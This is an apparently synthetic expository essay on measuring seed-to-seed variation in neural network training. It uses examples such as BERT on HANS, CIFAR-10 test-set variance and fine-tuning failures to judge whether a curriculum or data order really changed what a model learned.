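# Seed-to-seed variation as the baseline for claims that data order changed what a neural network learned

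## What a claim about data order has to be compared with

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives good answers on a set of examples. The network sees the examples a few at a time, and the order in which it sees them, the data order, is usually random. Some researchers instead use a curriculum, an order chosen by a rule such as easy examples first, and sometimes report that it changed what the network learned. But two networks trained on the same data also turn out different when they see it in different random orders or start from different random weights. A difference has to stand out from this ordinary variation before anyone can attribute it to the curriculum.

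### Runs and seeds

Most networks learn by some version of stochastic gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answers are. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, controls how far they move. An epoch is one full pass through the examples.

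A run is one complete training of one network. In pretraining, the first and broad training of a model, a run starts from random weights, called the initialization. In fine-tuning, the later training on a narrower task, only newly added parts of the network start from random weights. In both cases, the program normally also shuffles the training examples. A random number generator determines both the random weights and the shuffling, and the random seed is the number that fixes its output. Changing the seed therefore usually changes both the initialization and the data order. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times this way, with the same recipe but different initial weights and shuffling. The seed spread is the amount by which a measured quantity varies across such runs.

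Changing the seed usually changes both the initial weights and the data order, but this needs checking in each case. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that read images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights but was never passed to the code that shuffles the data. As the paper discloses, all three runs in each group therefore trained on the same batches in the same order. Their standard deviations describe variation from initialization alone and could not serve as a baseline for a claim about order. Other training recipes have more than the usual two sources of randomness. The image generators in *The FID Lottery* (2026) also receive fresh random noise at every training step, from a third random number generator.

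### Why the order matters at all

Each update moves the weights, and the next gradient depends on where the weights now are. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients on batches A and B, and H_A and H_B for the second derivatives of the two losses, which describe how fast each gradient changes as the weights move. After an update on A, the gradient on B is approximately g_B − η H_B g_A. The first term would be there in any order. The second exists only because A came first, as LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, points out. Swapping the batches gives a different extra term, and subtracting one endpoint from the other leaves

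θ(A then B) − θ(B then A) ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where θ stands for the weights. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this with an error that shrinks as η³. If the bracket were zero everywhere for every pair of batches, then in the limit of very small steps the order would make no difference, a point that *Commute Your Domains* (2025) makes for whole domains of training data.

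For example, suppose a toy network has one weight, w, and outputs w² whatever the input. The target is 0 for batch A and 2 for batch B. The loss, (w² − target)²/4, is not quadratic in w, and its gradient is w³ for A and w³ − 2w for B. Training starts at w = 1 with learning rate η = 0.1.

| Order | w after first update | Gradient for second update | Final w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9³ − 2 × 0.9 = −1.071 | 1.0071 |
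| B then A | 1 − 0.1 × (−1) = 1.1 | 1.1³ = 1.331 | 0.9669 |

At the starting point, w = 1, the two gradients are +1 and −1. If both updates had used those values, w would have returned to 1 in either order. Instead, the endpoints are 0.0402 apart. The formula predicts 0.04, because the second derivatives at the starting point are H_A = 3 and H_B = 1, and 0.01 × (1 × 1 − 3 × (−1)) = 0.04. With η = 0.01, the gap drops to 0.0004, a hundredth as large.

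The formula is just as accurate on real networks for one small step. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the gap on small image classifiers and found it within one percent of the prediction for learning rates up to 0.01. Over longer training, the formula is only roughly accurate. Sweeney used the bracket to predict which order of two datasets would give the lower loss on a third. In instruction fine-tuning, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time after one step per dataset and 73.1% after twenty, compared with 50% for guessing.

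The square on η also depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent doesn't use past gradients, but the common optimizer AdamW keeps a running average of them, and an early gradient stays in that average for more steps than a late one. In a second paper, *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), Sweeney shows that the effect of order over a short window then generally scales with η itself. In a worked example with a 16-step window, the weight of a batch's gradient in the final result falls from 0.815 in the first position to 0.100 in the last. Independent reshuffling can average this effect out across windows, so the result is not enough by itself to determine how far whole runs drift apart.

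### Two rules that fit the same data

Networks can have different final weights without having learned anything different. The interesting claims are about the learned mechanism, the internal computation a trained network uses to produce its answers. A running example comes from *Sometimes I am a Tree*, in which Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. A model can do this with the word-position rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or with the grammatical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary instead.

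For *My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait*, both rules give *Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?* For *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*, they part. The grammatical rule gives *Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?* and the word-position rule gives *Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?*

The two rules agree on every question in the training data, so a network that follows either one has 100% in-distribution accuracy, the score on new examples of the same kind. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the score on examples that differ systematically from the training data, here sentences on which the rules disagree. A network that follows the grammatical rule scores 100% on these, and one that follows the word-position rule scores 0%. Both rules fit the training data and score equally well in-distribution, a condition called underspecification, so something else must determine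 which rule each run learns. Two candidates are the order of the examples and the initial weights.

*What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning? (2026)* compares a short-to-long curriculum with the ordinary order on artificial languages. The curriculum has six stages, one for each sentence length from three to eight words, and each stage also mixes in 5% from every earlier length to limit forgetting. If the stages are equal in size, the curriculum contains five three-word sentences for every three eight-word ones, whereas the ordinary data has equal numbers. So the curriculum changes the mixture as well as the order. LeDoux distinguishes these two changes. A claim about data order needs a comparison between runs that train on the same examples the same number of times.

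Reordering the same data by one property can also reorder it by others. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted a large mixed text collection by linguistic difficulty, and because some sources are harder than others, the sorting also changed when each source appeared. An effect found there would still be an effect of order, but it might have little to do with difficulty.

### The claim, stated precisely

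A random shuffle is one particular order, chosen from more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders for just a hundred examples, and it measurably affects the trained model. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that language models assign slightly higher probability to text that came later in training. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of two families of open models. In all but six, the correlation between these probabilities and the original shuffled order was so strong that the odds of it arising by chance were at most one in a hundred million.

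A curriculum run and a shuffled run each produce one network from one particular data order. Comparing the two networks is evidence about curricula only if the shuffled run is typical of shuffled runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as sampling, where a dataset and a training recipe define a probability distribution over trained networks and each run draws one network from it.

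Suppose M is some measurement of a trained network, such as its out-of-distribution accuracy. Training many networks, each with a random initialization and a random data order, gives a distribution of M called P_random. These runs are the random-order baseline. Training networks with initializations drawn the same way, but with the data order set by the curriculum, gives P_curriculum. The only randomness left in the order is what the curriculum's rule doesn't specify, such as the order among equally easy examples. The claim that the curriculum changed the mechanism then means that P_curriculum differs from P_random for an M that tracks the mechanism.

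The baseline also has to match the curriculum in whether it repeats the same order every epoch. LeDoux trained networks on addition modulo 9,973 and found that two orders, each repeated every epoch, led to 99.5% test accuracy, while a fresh shuffle every epoch led to 0.30%. One of the two repeated orders was random. Someone who compared only the designed order with fresh shuffling would have credited the design with an effect that repetition alone could produce.

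One run from each distribution cannot show that the two differ. The following invented scores are the out-of-distribution accuracies, in percent, of sixteen question-forming networks, all with perfect in-distribution accuracy.

| Invented scores | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Run 7 | Run 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 2 | 97 | 5 | 0 | 94 | 3 | 99 | 1 |
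| Curriculum | 96 | 4 | 98 | 1 | 95 | 2 | 99 | 93 |

A researcher who had trained only the first pair would report that the curriculum taught the network grammar, by a margin of 94 points, while one who had trained only the second would report the opposite, by 93. Five of the eight curriculum runs and three of the eight random-order runs favour the grammatical rule. This small difference is weak evidence that the curriculum helped, because randomly dividing the same sixteen scores into two groups of eight gives a split at least as uneven about 62% of the time.

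Real experiments go wrong in the same way. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on pairs of mathematical skills in both orders. The largest order effect among six pairs was 0.062 in accuracy, which passed their threshold for three seeds. Two repeats of the same protocol gave +0.010 and −0.015. Picking the largest effect made a failure to replicate more likely, because the largest of several measured effects tends to be partly due to chance.

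Inferring from one score each that recipe B is worse than recipe A assumes that running A again would give the same score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe having made this assumption in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. When they retrained one configuration with new seeds, the score moved by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been interpreting. The spread can be much larger for generalization than for loss. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) compared 278 pretraining runs with similar loss and found a sevenfold range in how well the networks later generalized.

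Fixing the shuffle seed makes a comparison reproducible but does not measure its uncertainty, as Sweeney notes in a paper on optimizer memory. In a test of two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each, comparisons based on one shuffle per mixture had the wrong sign in 16.5% to 43.7% of cases, depending on the learning rate.

### This run, the typical run, and how often

"The order changed what the network learned" can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

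A claim about data order can mean that the order changed this particular run. The run should then be compared with the network that the same initialization would have produced under another order, with everything else held fixed. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses a similar setting, fixing the initialization and the order to study how one specific model depends on its training data. A single pair of runs can be enough if repeating a run with nothing changed produces the same network. It may not, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different sequence each time. *The FID Lottery* includes 24 retrainings with every seed fixed to measure this effect.

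The claim that data order changed what a network learned is not very informative because it is almost always true. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied partly trained networks, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on identical batches. Early in training from scratch, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. A different first batch changes many weights at once. Pretrained networks were far more stable, so the claim is slightly more informative for fine-tuning. In both cases, the claim leaves open what the same curriculum would do from another initialization.

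A claim about the typical outcome concerns the mean or median of M over many runs, which is usually what a practitioner choosing a recipe wants to know. Testing it takes several runs with the intervention and several without. Such a claim is about the training procedure, which Sellam and colleagues distinguish from the artifact, the particular model that the procedure produced. They also separate paired from unpaired designs. In a paired design, each run with the intervention has a partner without it that shares its starting point, so chance effects common to both can cancel. For a curriculum, that would mean using the same initializations in both groups.

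The last version is about how often an outcome occurs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a curriculum raises the share of runs that learn the grammatical rule from 5% to 15%. The median run still follows the word-position rule, but the grammatical rule is learned three times as often. Averages can also miss a change completely. If every random-order run scored 50%, while half the curriculum runs scored 0% and half scored 100%, the mean would be 50% in both cases. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give an example that involves removing data instead of reordering it. In a small regression task, leaving out one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of retrained networks vary much more.

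Frequencies matter most when runs fall into two separate groups with few in between, as Qin and colleagues found for some mixtures of training data. The mean then mostly reflects the share of runs in each group. In the invented table, the mean rises from about 38% to 61%, but hardly any run scores near either figure. It would be a mistake to read the rise as each network getting 23 points better at grammar.

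Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that averaging over seeds is itself a decision about what needs explaining, because it treats the details of individual runs as noise. That is reasonable for a claim about the typical run, but when the claim is about frequencies, the disagreement between runs is the result. In *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), which trained three seeds in each of 25 conditions, the disagreement could not be averaged away, because in eight conditions the seeds differed on which way the network leaned. The paper declined to assign a mechanism to any single condition, and counted a difference between conditions only if it exceeded the range across seeds. Three runs are enough to reveal such a disagreement, but they give only a very rough estimate of a frequency. Two successes in three are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere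 from about 10% to 99%.

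## Choosing a measure: equal test scores can hide different generalization

Comparing P_curriculum with P_random requires a measurement M, and the seed spread depends heavily on the choice of M. The same runs can be almost identical on one measure and vary across most of the scale on another. So there is no single figure for how much reshuffling changes a network, and the spread in test accuracy may be useless as a baseline for a claim about mechanism.

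### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In the best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and trained for three epochs. They differed in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. Both changed together, so the experiment measures their joint effect.

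MNLI has a development set of 9,815 pairs of the same kind, held out from training. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on it. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs labeled the same 6,526 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. By these measures alone, the runs look interchangeable.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same networks on HANS, a dataset that McCoy had built with Ellie Pavlick and Linzen to detect shortcuts. One likely shortcut is the word-overlap rule, which answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. *The doctor visited the lawyer* doesn't entail *The lawyer visited the doctor*, but the words are the same, so the rule gives the wrong answer. On pairs like this, a network that follows the overlap rule scores 0%, one that keeps track of subject and object scores 100%, and one that guesses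 scores 50%. (HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into "no entailment", so there are two possible answers.)

HANS also includes overlapping pairs for which "entailment" is correct. These are needed because a network that always answered "no entailment" would score 100% on the swapped sentences without using syntax. All 100 runs scored between 93% and 98% on the pairs for which "entailment" is correct, so none had stopped giving that answer. The accuracies below are for the pairs on which the overlap rule fails.

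| Overlapping words, no entailment | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase (*the judge behind the manager*) | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause (*the banker who the tourists saw*) | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction (*the presidents and the tourists*) | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
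| Passive (*the senators were helped by the managers*) | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The same networks' accuracy on the subject–object swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, a spread about 55 times as wide as on the development set.

The results suggest that the runs differ in how heavily they rely on the word-overlap shortcut. They don't show that some runs learned syntax and others learned word overlap, because even the best run on the swaps scores only modestly above guessing. On passives, the runs hardly differ because the shortcut causes errors in every run.

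An overall HANS score would have hidden most of this. A network that always follows the overlap rule is right on the half of the test where the rule works and wrong on the other half, so it scores 50%, the same as a network that guesses. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several language models with ten seeds each and looked at overall scores. The gap between the best and worst run on HANS was about 4 points, which is still noticeable next to the very stable MNLI scores but far smaller than 66.

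Earlier studies had found large variation on artificial tasks. As McCoy and colleagues recount, Noah Weber and two co-authors trained 50 networks on a symbol-replacement task in 2018. All 50 scored above 99% in-distribution, but their scores on the most variable out-of-distribution test ranged from near 0% to over 90%. Researchers design the training data for such tasks to leave out certain cases, whereas MNLI consists of natural language and nobody had designed it to be ambiguous.

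McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can stop at many points that fit the data equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. They also guessed that networks would vary even more if pretraining were repeated, and Sellam and colleagues later confirmed this. On HANS pairs without entailment, agreement between two fine-tuned networks fell from 88% to 82% when their pretraining seeds also differed, about twice the drop on MNLI.

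### Underspecified pipelines

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a pipeline for training and validating a predictor underspecified when it can return many different predictors with equally good test scores. One trained network is not enough to reveal this. To look for underspecification, researchers can train several networks that differ only in something the pipeline leaves open, such as the random seed, check that their test scores match, and then apply stress tests, which probe particular ways in which real use may differ from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues found that predictors with similar test scores performed differently on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

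They distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch, where the training data favour a solution that is wrong for the intended use. The HANS results seem to contain both. All 100 runs fail on passives, which looks like a mismatch between MNLI and the test. On the swaps, some runs fail completely and others do much better, so the training data did not determine the behaviour. The distinction is useful for claims about data order because underspecified behaviour is the kind that reshuffling alone can change.

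In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification* (2025) simulated comparisons between models and found that even seed variability of around 1% substantially raises the evidence needed to claim that one model is better. It builds on an earlier estimate that left out training variation and put the chance of a false claim of superiority above 5% in 86% of the field's classification papers and 53% of its segmentation papers.

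The pattern also appears in current models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognizer that contains a two-billion-parameter language model on 460 hours of clean recordings, with six different seeds. On held-out recordings from the same source, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the best seed on the first test was the worst on the second.

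This case is closer to a pure data-order experiment than the BERT one. Every trainable weight started from the same released value, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Ginjala and colleagues retrained four of the runs without dropout, and the standard deviation of their main fairness measure was still 78% as large. This suggests that data order caused more of the variation than dropout did. They don't claim that data order caused all of the remaining variation, because they didn't force the hardware to add numbers in a fixed sequence.

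They also combined three seeds with three levels of audio compression to get nine networks. For each network, they measured the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups of speakers, divided by the overall error rate. When speakers were grouped by ethnicity, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in this measure and compression 8.3%. When they were grouped by age, the seed explained 4.9% and compression 90.8%. The effect of compression was therefore hard to distinguish from that of reseeding on the ethnicity measure, but much larger on the age measure.

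### Why most of the spread in test accuracy is harmless

However, there is a good argument that many gaps between runs are accidents of the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained small image classifiers 60,000 times at each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. By comparison, the two leading methods were less than a point apart for most of the benchmark's history.

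Jordan then split the test images into two halves of 5,000 to check whether lucky seeds produce better networks, which should do well on both halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02% better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

Fully trained networks make nearly independent errors on different test images. In one pair of images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

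Independent errors are enough to produce the whole pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every run gets 9,022 of 10,000 test images right and 138 wrong, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the remaining 840 right. The average accuracy is then 94.42%, with a standard deviation of √(840 × ¼) ≈ 14.5 images, or 0.145 percentage points. Among 60,000 runs, the highest and lowest accuracies would be more than a point apart even though no run is better than another at classifying photographs, and a new test set would rank the runs differently.

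In the general case, write ε_i for the share of runs that get example i wrong, and n for the number of test examples. If errors are independent, the variance of test accuracy across runs is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i (1 − ε_i).

With the error rates that Jordan measured, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145%, and the observed value is 0.149%. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance estimates the variance due to real differences between runs, those that would persist on unlimited new images of the same kind. The corresponding standard deviation is √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034% from these rounded figures, and Jordan reports 0.033%.

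Jordan also shows why some spread on a finite test set is unavoidable. The argument relies on calibration across runs, which means, for example, that of the images that 30% of runs call a cat, about 30% are cats. Take a task with two classes and an image that a share q of runs call positive. Given calibration, the image is positive with probability q, in which case a share 1 − q of runs are wrong, and negative with probability 1 − q, in which case a share q are wrong. The expected error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance of a single run's error on that image is q(1 − q) in either case, which is half as much. Averaging over n test images gives

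variance of test accuracy ≈ error rate / (2n),

as long as real differences between runs are negligible. A two-class task with 5% error and 10,000 test examples should thus have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. This is a handy first check on a published claim, since a curriculum that gains 0.2 points there in one run has gained roughly what a lucky test set could provide.

### Where the harmless account stops

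Jordan's result applies to accuracy on familiar data after full training, and he says explicitly that it fails elsewhere. After only 4 epochs, the standard deviation would be 0.22% if errors were independent, but the observed value is 0.56%, so nearly all of the spread is real. Model size can also matter. When Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.21% for the smaller version and 2.08% for the larger one, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable.

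Longer training does not always reduce the spread between seeds. *The FID Lottery* measured how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones, and the spread between seeds stayed at around 1–2% of the average score throughout training.

Even where the account holds and runs are equally accurate, they may not have learned the same thing. In one of Jordan's experiments, two networks trained for 128 epochs from different seeds gave different predictions for 5.2% of test images, almost as many as a typical run in the main experiment got wrong.

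The most important exception for claims about mechanism is distribution shift, when the test examples come from a different distribution than the training examples. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and used the same subtraction to estimate the real spread on five sets of test images.

| Test images | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034% |
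| ImageNet-V2, collected to resemble ImageNet | 0.071% |
| ObjectNet, shifted | 0.179% |
| ImageNet-R, shifted | 0.181% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, shifted | 0.257% |

On the sketches, a group of about 50 runs should include a pair whose real accuracies differ by more than a percentage point. Such differences are small compared with those on HANS. Accuracy on an unfamiliar test set seems to vary greatly between runs only when the test set also distinguishes between solutions that fit the training data equally well.

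The runs that did well on one kind of shifted image were mostly not the ones that did well on another. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like pictures, and essentially none of the variation on ObjectNet. So there is little sign that some seeds are robust in general. A researcher who wants to know whether a curriculum made networks rely less on texture, for example, can't substitute just any out-of-distribution test for one that measures reliance on texture.

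### Errors that move together

Errors are correlated across examples on the HANS swaps, but much less so on CIFAR-10. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of a test score into a part from each example's own instability and a part from the covariance between examples, and found that the covariance dominates on the unstable tests. Jordan's estimate of the real spread is the same covariance, averaged over pairs of examples.

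A simplified case shows how strong the effect is. If each of n examples has the same chance p of being right, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the score is

p(1 − p) [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With p = 0.5 and 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is 1.6 points if ρ = 0 and 15.9 points if ρ = 0.1. Adding more examples shrinks the second term in the bracket but doesn't change the first, so with ρ = 0.1 the standard deviation would still be 15.8 points on a test set of a million examples.

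For the swaps in HANS, with a mean of 19%, independent errors on a thousand pairs would give a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, but the observed value is 17 points. This is probably because the pairs all pose nearly the same problem, so a run that relies on word overlap gets many of them wrong together.

One response to this instability is to reduce it. Zhou and colleagues mostly take this approach, partly by building tests with more linguistic variety. *ConjNLI* (2020), an inference test about sentences with conjunctions, suggests that this can work. Across ten seeds of the language model RoBERTa, the average score was 64.48% with a standard deviation of 0.59 points, most of it from independent errors. Such stability is desirable for comparing models.

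A varied test is less clearly the better choice for someone asking which rule a network learned, because it mixes many phenomena, and changes in how a network handles one of them can disappear in the total. Scores on a test made from a single template are volatile partly because the test isolates one choice. However, a thousand sentences from one template provide something closer to one observation per run than to a thousand, so precision has to come from training more networks.

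This also means that the usual error bar is the wrong one. Researchers often compute it by resampling the test examples, which measures uncertainty about one trained network. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the variation from resampling. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The error bar from resampling became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.273 to 1.219. If the variation across seeds had come from independent errors, the larger test should have removed much of it.

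### Lucky seeds in certified robustness

Jordan's split-half experiment can be repeated for any measure. Le and Cao (2026) repeated it for certified robustness in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. A network is certifiably robust on an image if a verification program can prove that no pixel change smaller than some size ε would alter its answer. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST and ten to detect frost in satellite images of Mars, then ran the verifier on 100 test images per network.

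The MNIST networks had a mean accuracy of 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At ε = 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For Mars Frost, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for robustness. Le and Cao also collected 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

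The contrast with accuracy is somewhat inflated because Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold, which kept the accuracies close together. The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per image, so some of the spread may reflect how hard each network is to analyse rather than how easy it is to fool. Even so, a standard deviation of 28.9 is too large to dismiss as noise.

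Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the networks' scores to see whether seeds that scored well on one half also scored well on the other. On MNIST, the correlation was between 96.6% and 98.9%, depending on ε, so some of these networks really are much easier to certify than others. Jordan found the opposite for accuracy. On Mars Frost, the correlation ranged from 83.4% down to 31.1%.

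Le and Cao conclude that one can't count on a lucky seed to carry over. That seems right as practical advice, but the correlation of 0.311 between halves is weak evidence that the Mars Frost differences are only noise. It is the lowest of six, and with ten networks its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79. Each half also contains only 50 images, which adds a lot of noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard correction for test length, turns 0.311 into a reliability of about 0.47 for all 100 images. The observed standard deviation at that ε was 5.9 points, so the standard deviation without this noise would be around 4. This is a rough estimate, but it is still about twenty times the spread in accuracy.

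### Picking the measure in practice

A claim about mechanism should rest on a measure for which the rival mechanisms predict different answers. For the question-forming networks, that means testing sentences on which the word-position rule and the grammatical rule disagree, such as the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing. Scoring only the first word, *Does* or *Doesn't*, has an advantage over scoring the whole question because it shows which rule a network used even when the network picks the right auxiliary and then garbles the rest. Questions that begin with any other word should go in a third category, because counting them as failures of grammar would wrongly credit the word-position rule.

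It also helps to check whether the measure just tracks overall accuracy. Ginjala and colleagues measured the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate across accents, which varied widely between seeds. But this ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, and adjusting for the overall rate left only 4% of the ratio's variance. A curriculum that changed the ratio might only have made the recognizer better or worse in general.

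Researchers also need to choose the measure in advance. HANS has 30 subcategories, so a researcher who trains a curriculum run and then reports whichever subcategory changed most will nearly always have a change to report. Ginjala and colleagues chose their main measure, the gap between ethnic groups, before seeing any results.

The seed spread then has to be calculated on that same measure, in the same setting. When Ginjala and colleagues moved from 460 hours of training data to a more varied 960 hours, the number of measures on which seeds mattered more than compression fell from 23 of 30 to 6. A spread calculated on another dataset could easily be too large or too small.

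Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT once with a curriculum and gets 40% on the subject–object swaps, 21 points above the average of the 100 randomly ordered runs. That is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for the swaps, and plenty of random orders do as well. The gain looks enormous only when compared with the 1.2-point range on the development set. A score of 20% on passives would be a smaller gain but much stronger evidence that the curriculum had an effect, because none of the 100 runs got above 4%.

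## How large the spread is in fine-tuning and pretraining

Published spreads give a rough idea in advance of how large an effect would have to be to stand out from seed-to-seed variation, but they can't replace a random-order baseline. If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ. With one run per recipe, a gap would therefore have to exceed about 2.8σ to be unlikely to arise by chance. This assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, which they often don't in fine-tuning on small datasets.

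### Runs that fail outright

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 25 times on each of several small datasets. They count a run as failed if it ends up scoring no higher than a classifier that always gives the most common answer. On RTE, an entailment task with two possible answers and about 2,500 training examples, that classifier gets 53%. With the recipe that BERT's creators recommended, the 25 runs averaged 50.9% and the best reached 67.5%, so a large share of them must have failed.

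The standard deviation on RTE was only 4.5 points, because failed runs all get similar scores. It was 25.6 points on CoLA, which tests whether the model can judge if sentences are grammatical, and where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 100.

Earlier work had blamed failed runs on small datasets. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues cut three larger datasets down to 1,000 examples each. Many more runs failed when they trained for the usual three epochs, but nearly all the extra failures disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset. So small datasets cause failures mainly because three epochs provide too few updates. On RTE, three epochs with 16 examples per batch is fewer than 500 updates.

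The failed runs do not fit the other popular explanation, catastrophic forgetting, in which learning the new task destroys what the network learned in pretraining. These runs had lost some of their ability to model language, but their training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), which is the loss from giving both answers equal probability. They had not learned the new task, so learning it could not have caused the forgetting. In the failed run that the paper examines layer by layer, the gradients in the bottom layers had nearly vanished, and only the top layers were still changing much.

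Mosbach and colleagues trace much of this to a detail of the optimizer. Adam, on which AdamW is based, keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. A standard correction compensates by multiplying the learning rate at step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

Adam's bias correction multiplies the step size by 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth. The original BERT recipe left the correction out, which made early steps three to six times larger. The remedy is to restore the correction, keep the learning rate small and train for 20 epochs.

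| Dataset and score | Original recipe: mean (standard deviation) | Remedy: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC (paraphrases), F1 score | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA, correlation × 100 | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

On CoLA, the remedy raised the average by 16.5 points but the best run by only 0.7. A curriculum that made early training gentler could produce the same pattern without changing what successful runs learn, so it helps to report the share of failed runs separately from the scores of the rest.

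Later papers also report failed runs. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) deliberately raised the learning rate, and between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. RTE appears twice among the tasks because two benchmark collections include it. The runs averaged 84.0% on one version and 69.6% on the other, where the standard deviation was 18.2 points. Three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3% would give exactly that mean and standard deviation, and 47% is about what a network gets on RTE by always giving the less common answer. The large spread therefore probably comes from two failed runs out of five, not from a broad scatter of abilities.

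### The same score with different answers

Some spread remains after the failed runs are excluded. Mosbach and colleagues attribute it to generalization, since runs with almost the same training loss still differed in accuracy on held-out examples. For RTE, this evidence is weaker than it looks because the held-out set has only 278 examples. Jordan's approximation for two-class tasks, in which the variance is the error rate divided by twice the number of examples, predicts a standard deviation of 2.4 points from independent errors alone, close to the observed 2.7. McCoy and colleagues provide better evidence that successful runs can generalize differently. None of their 100 BERTs failed, yet accuracy on the subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%.

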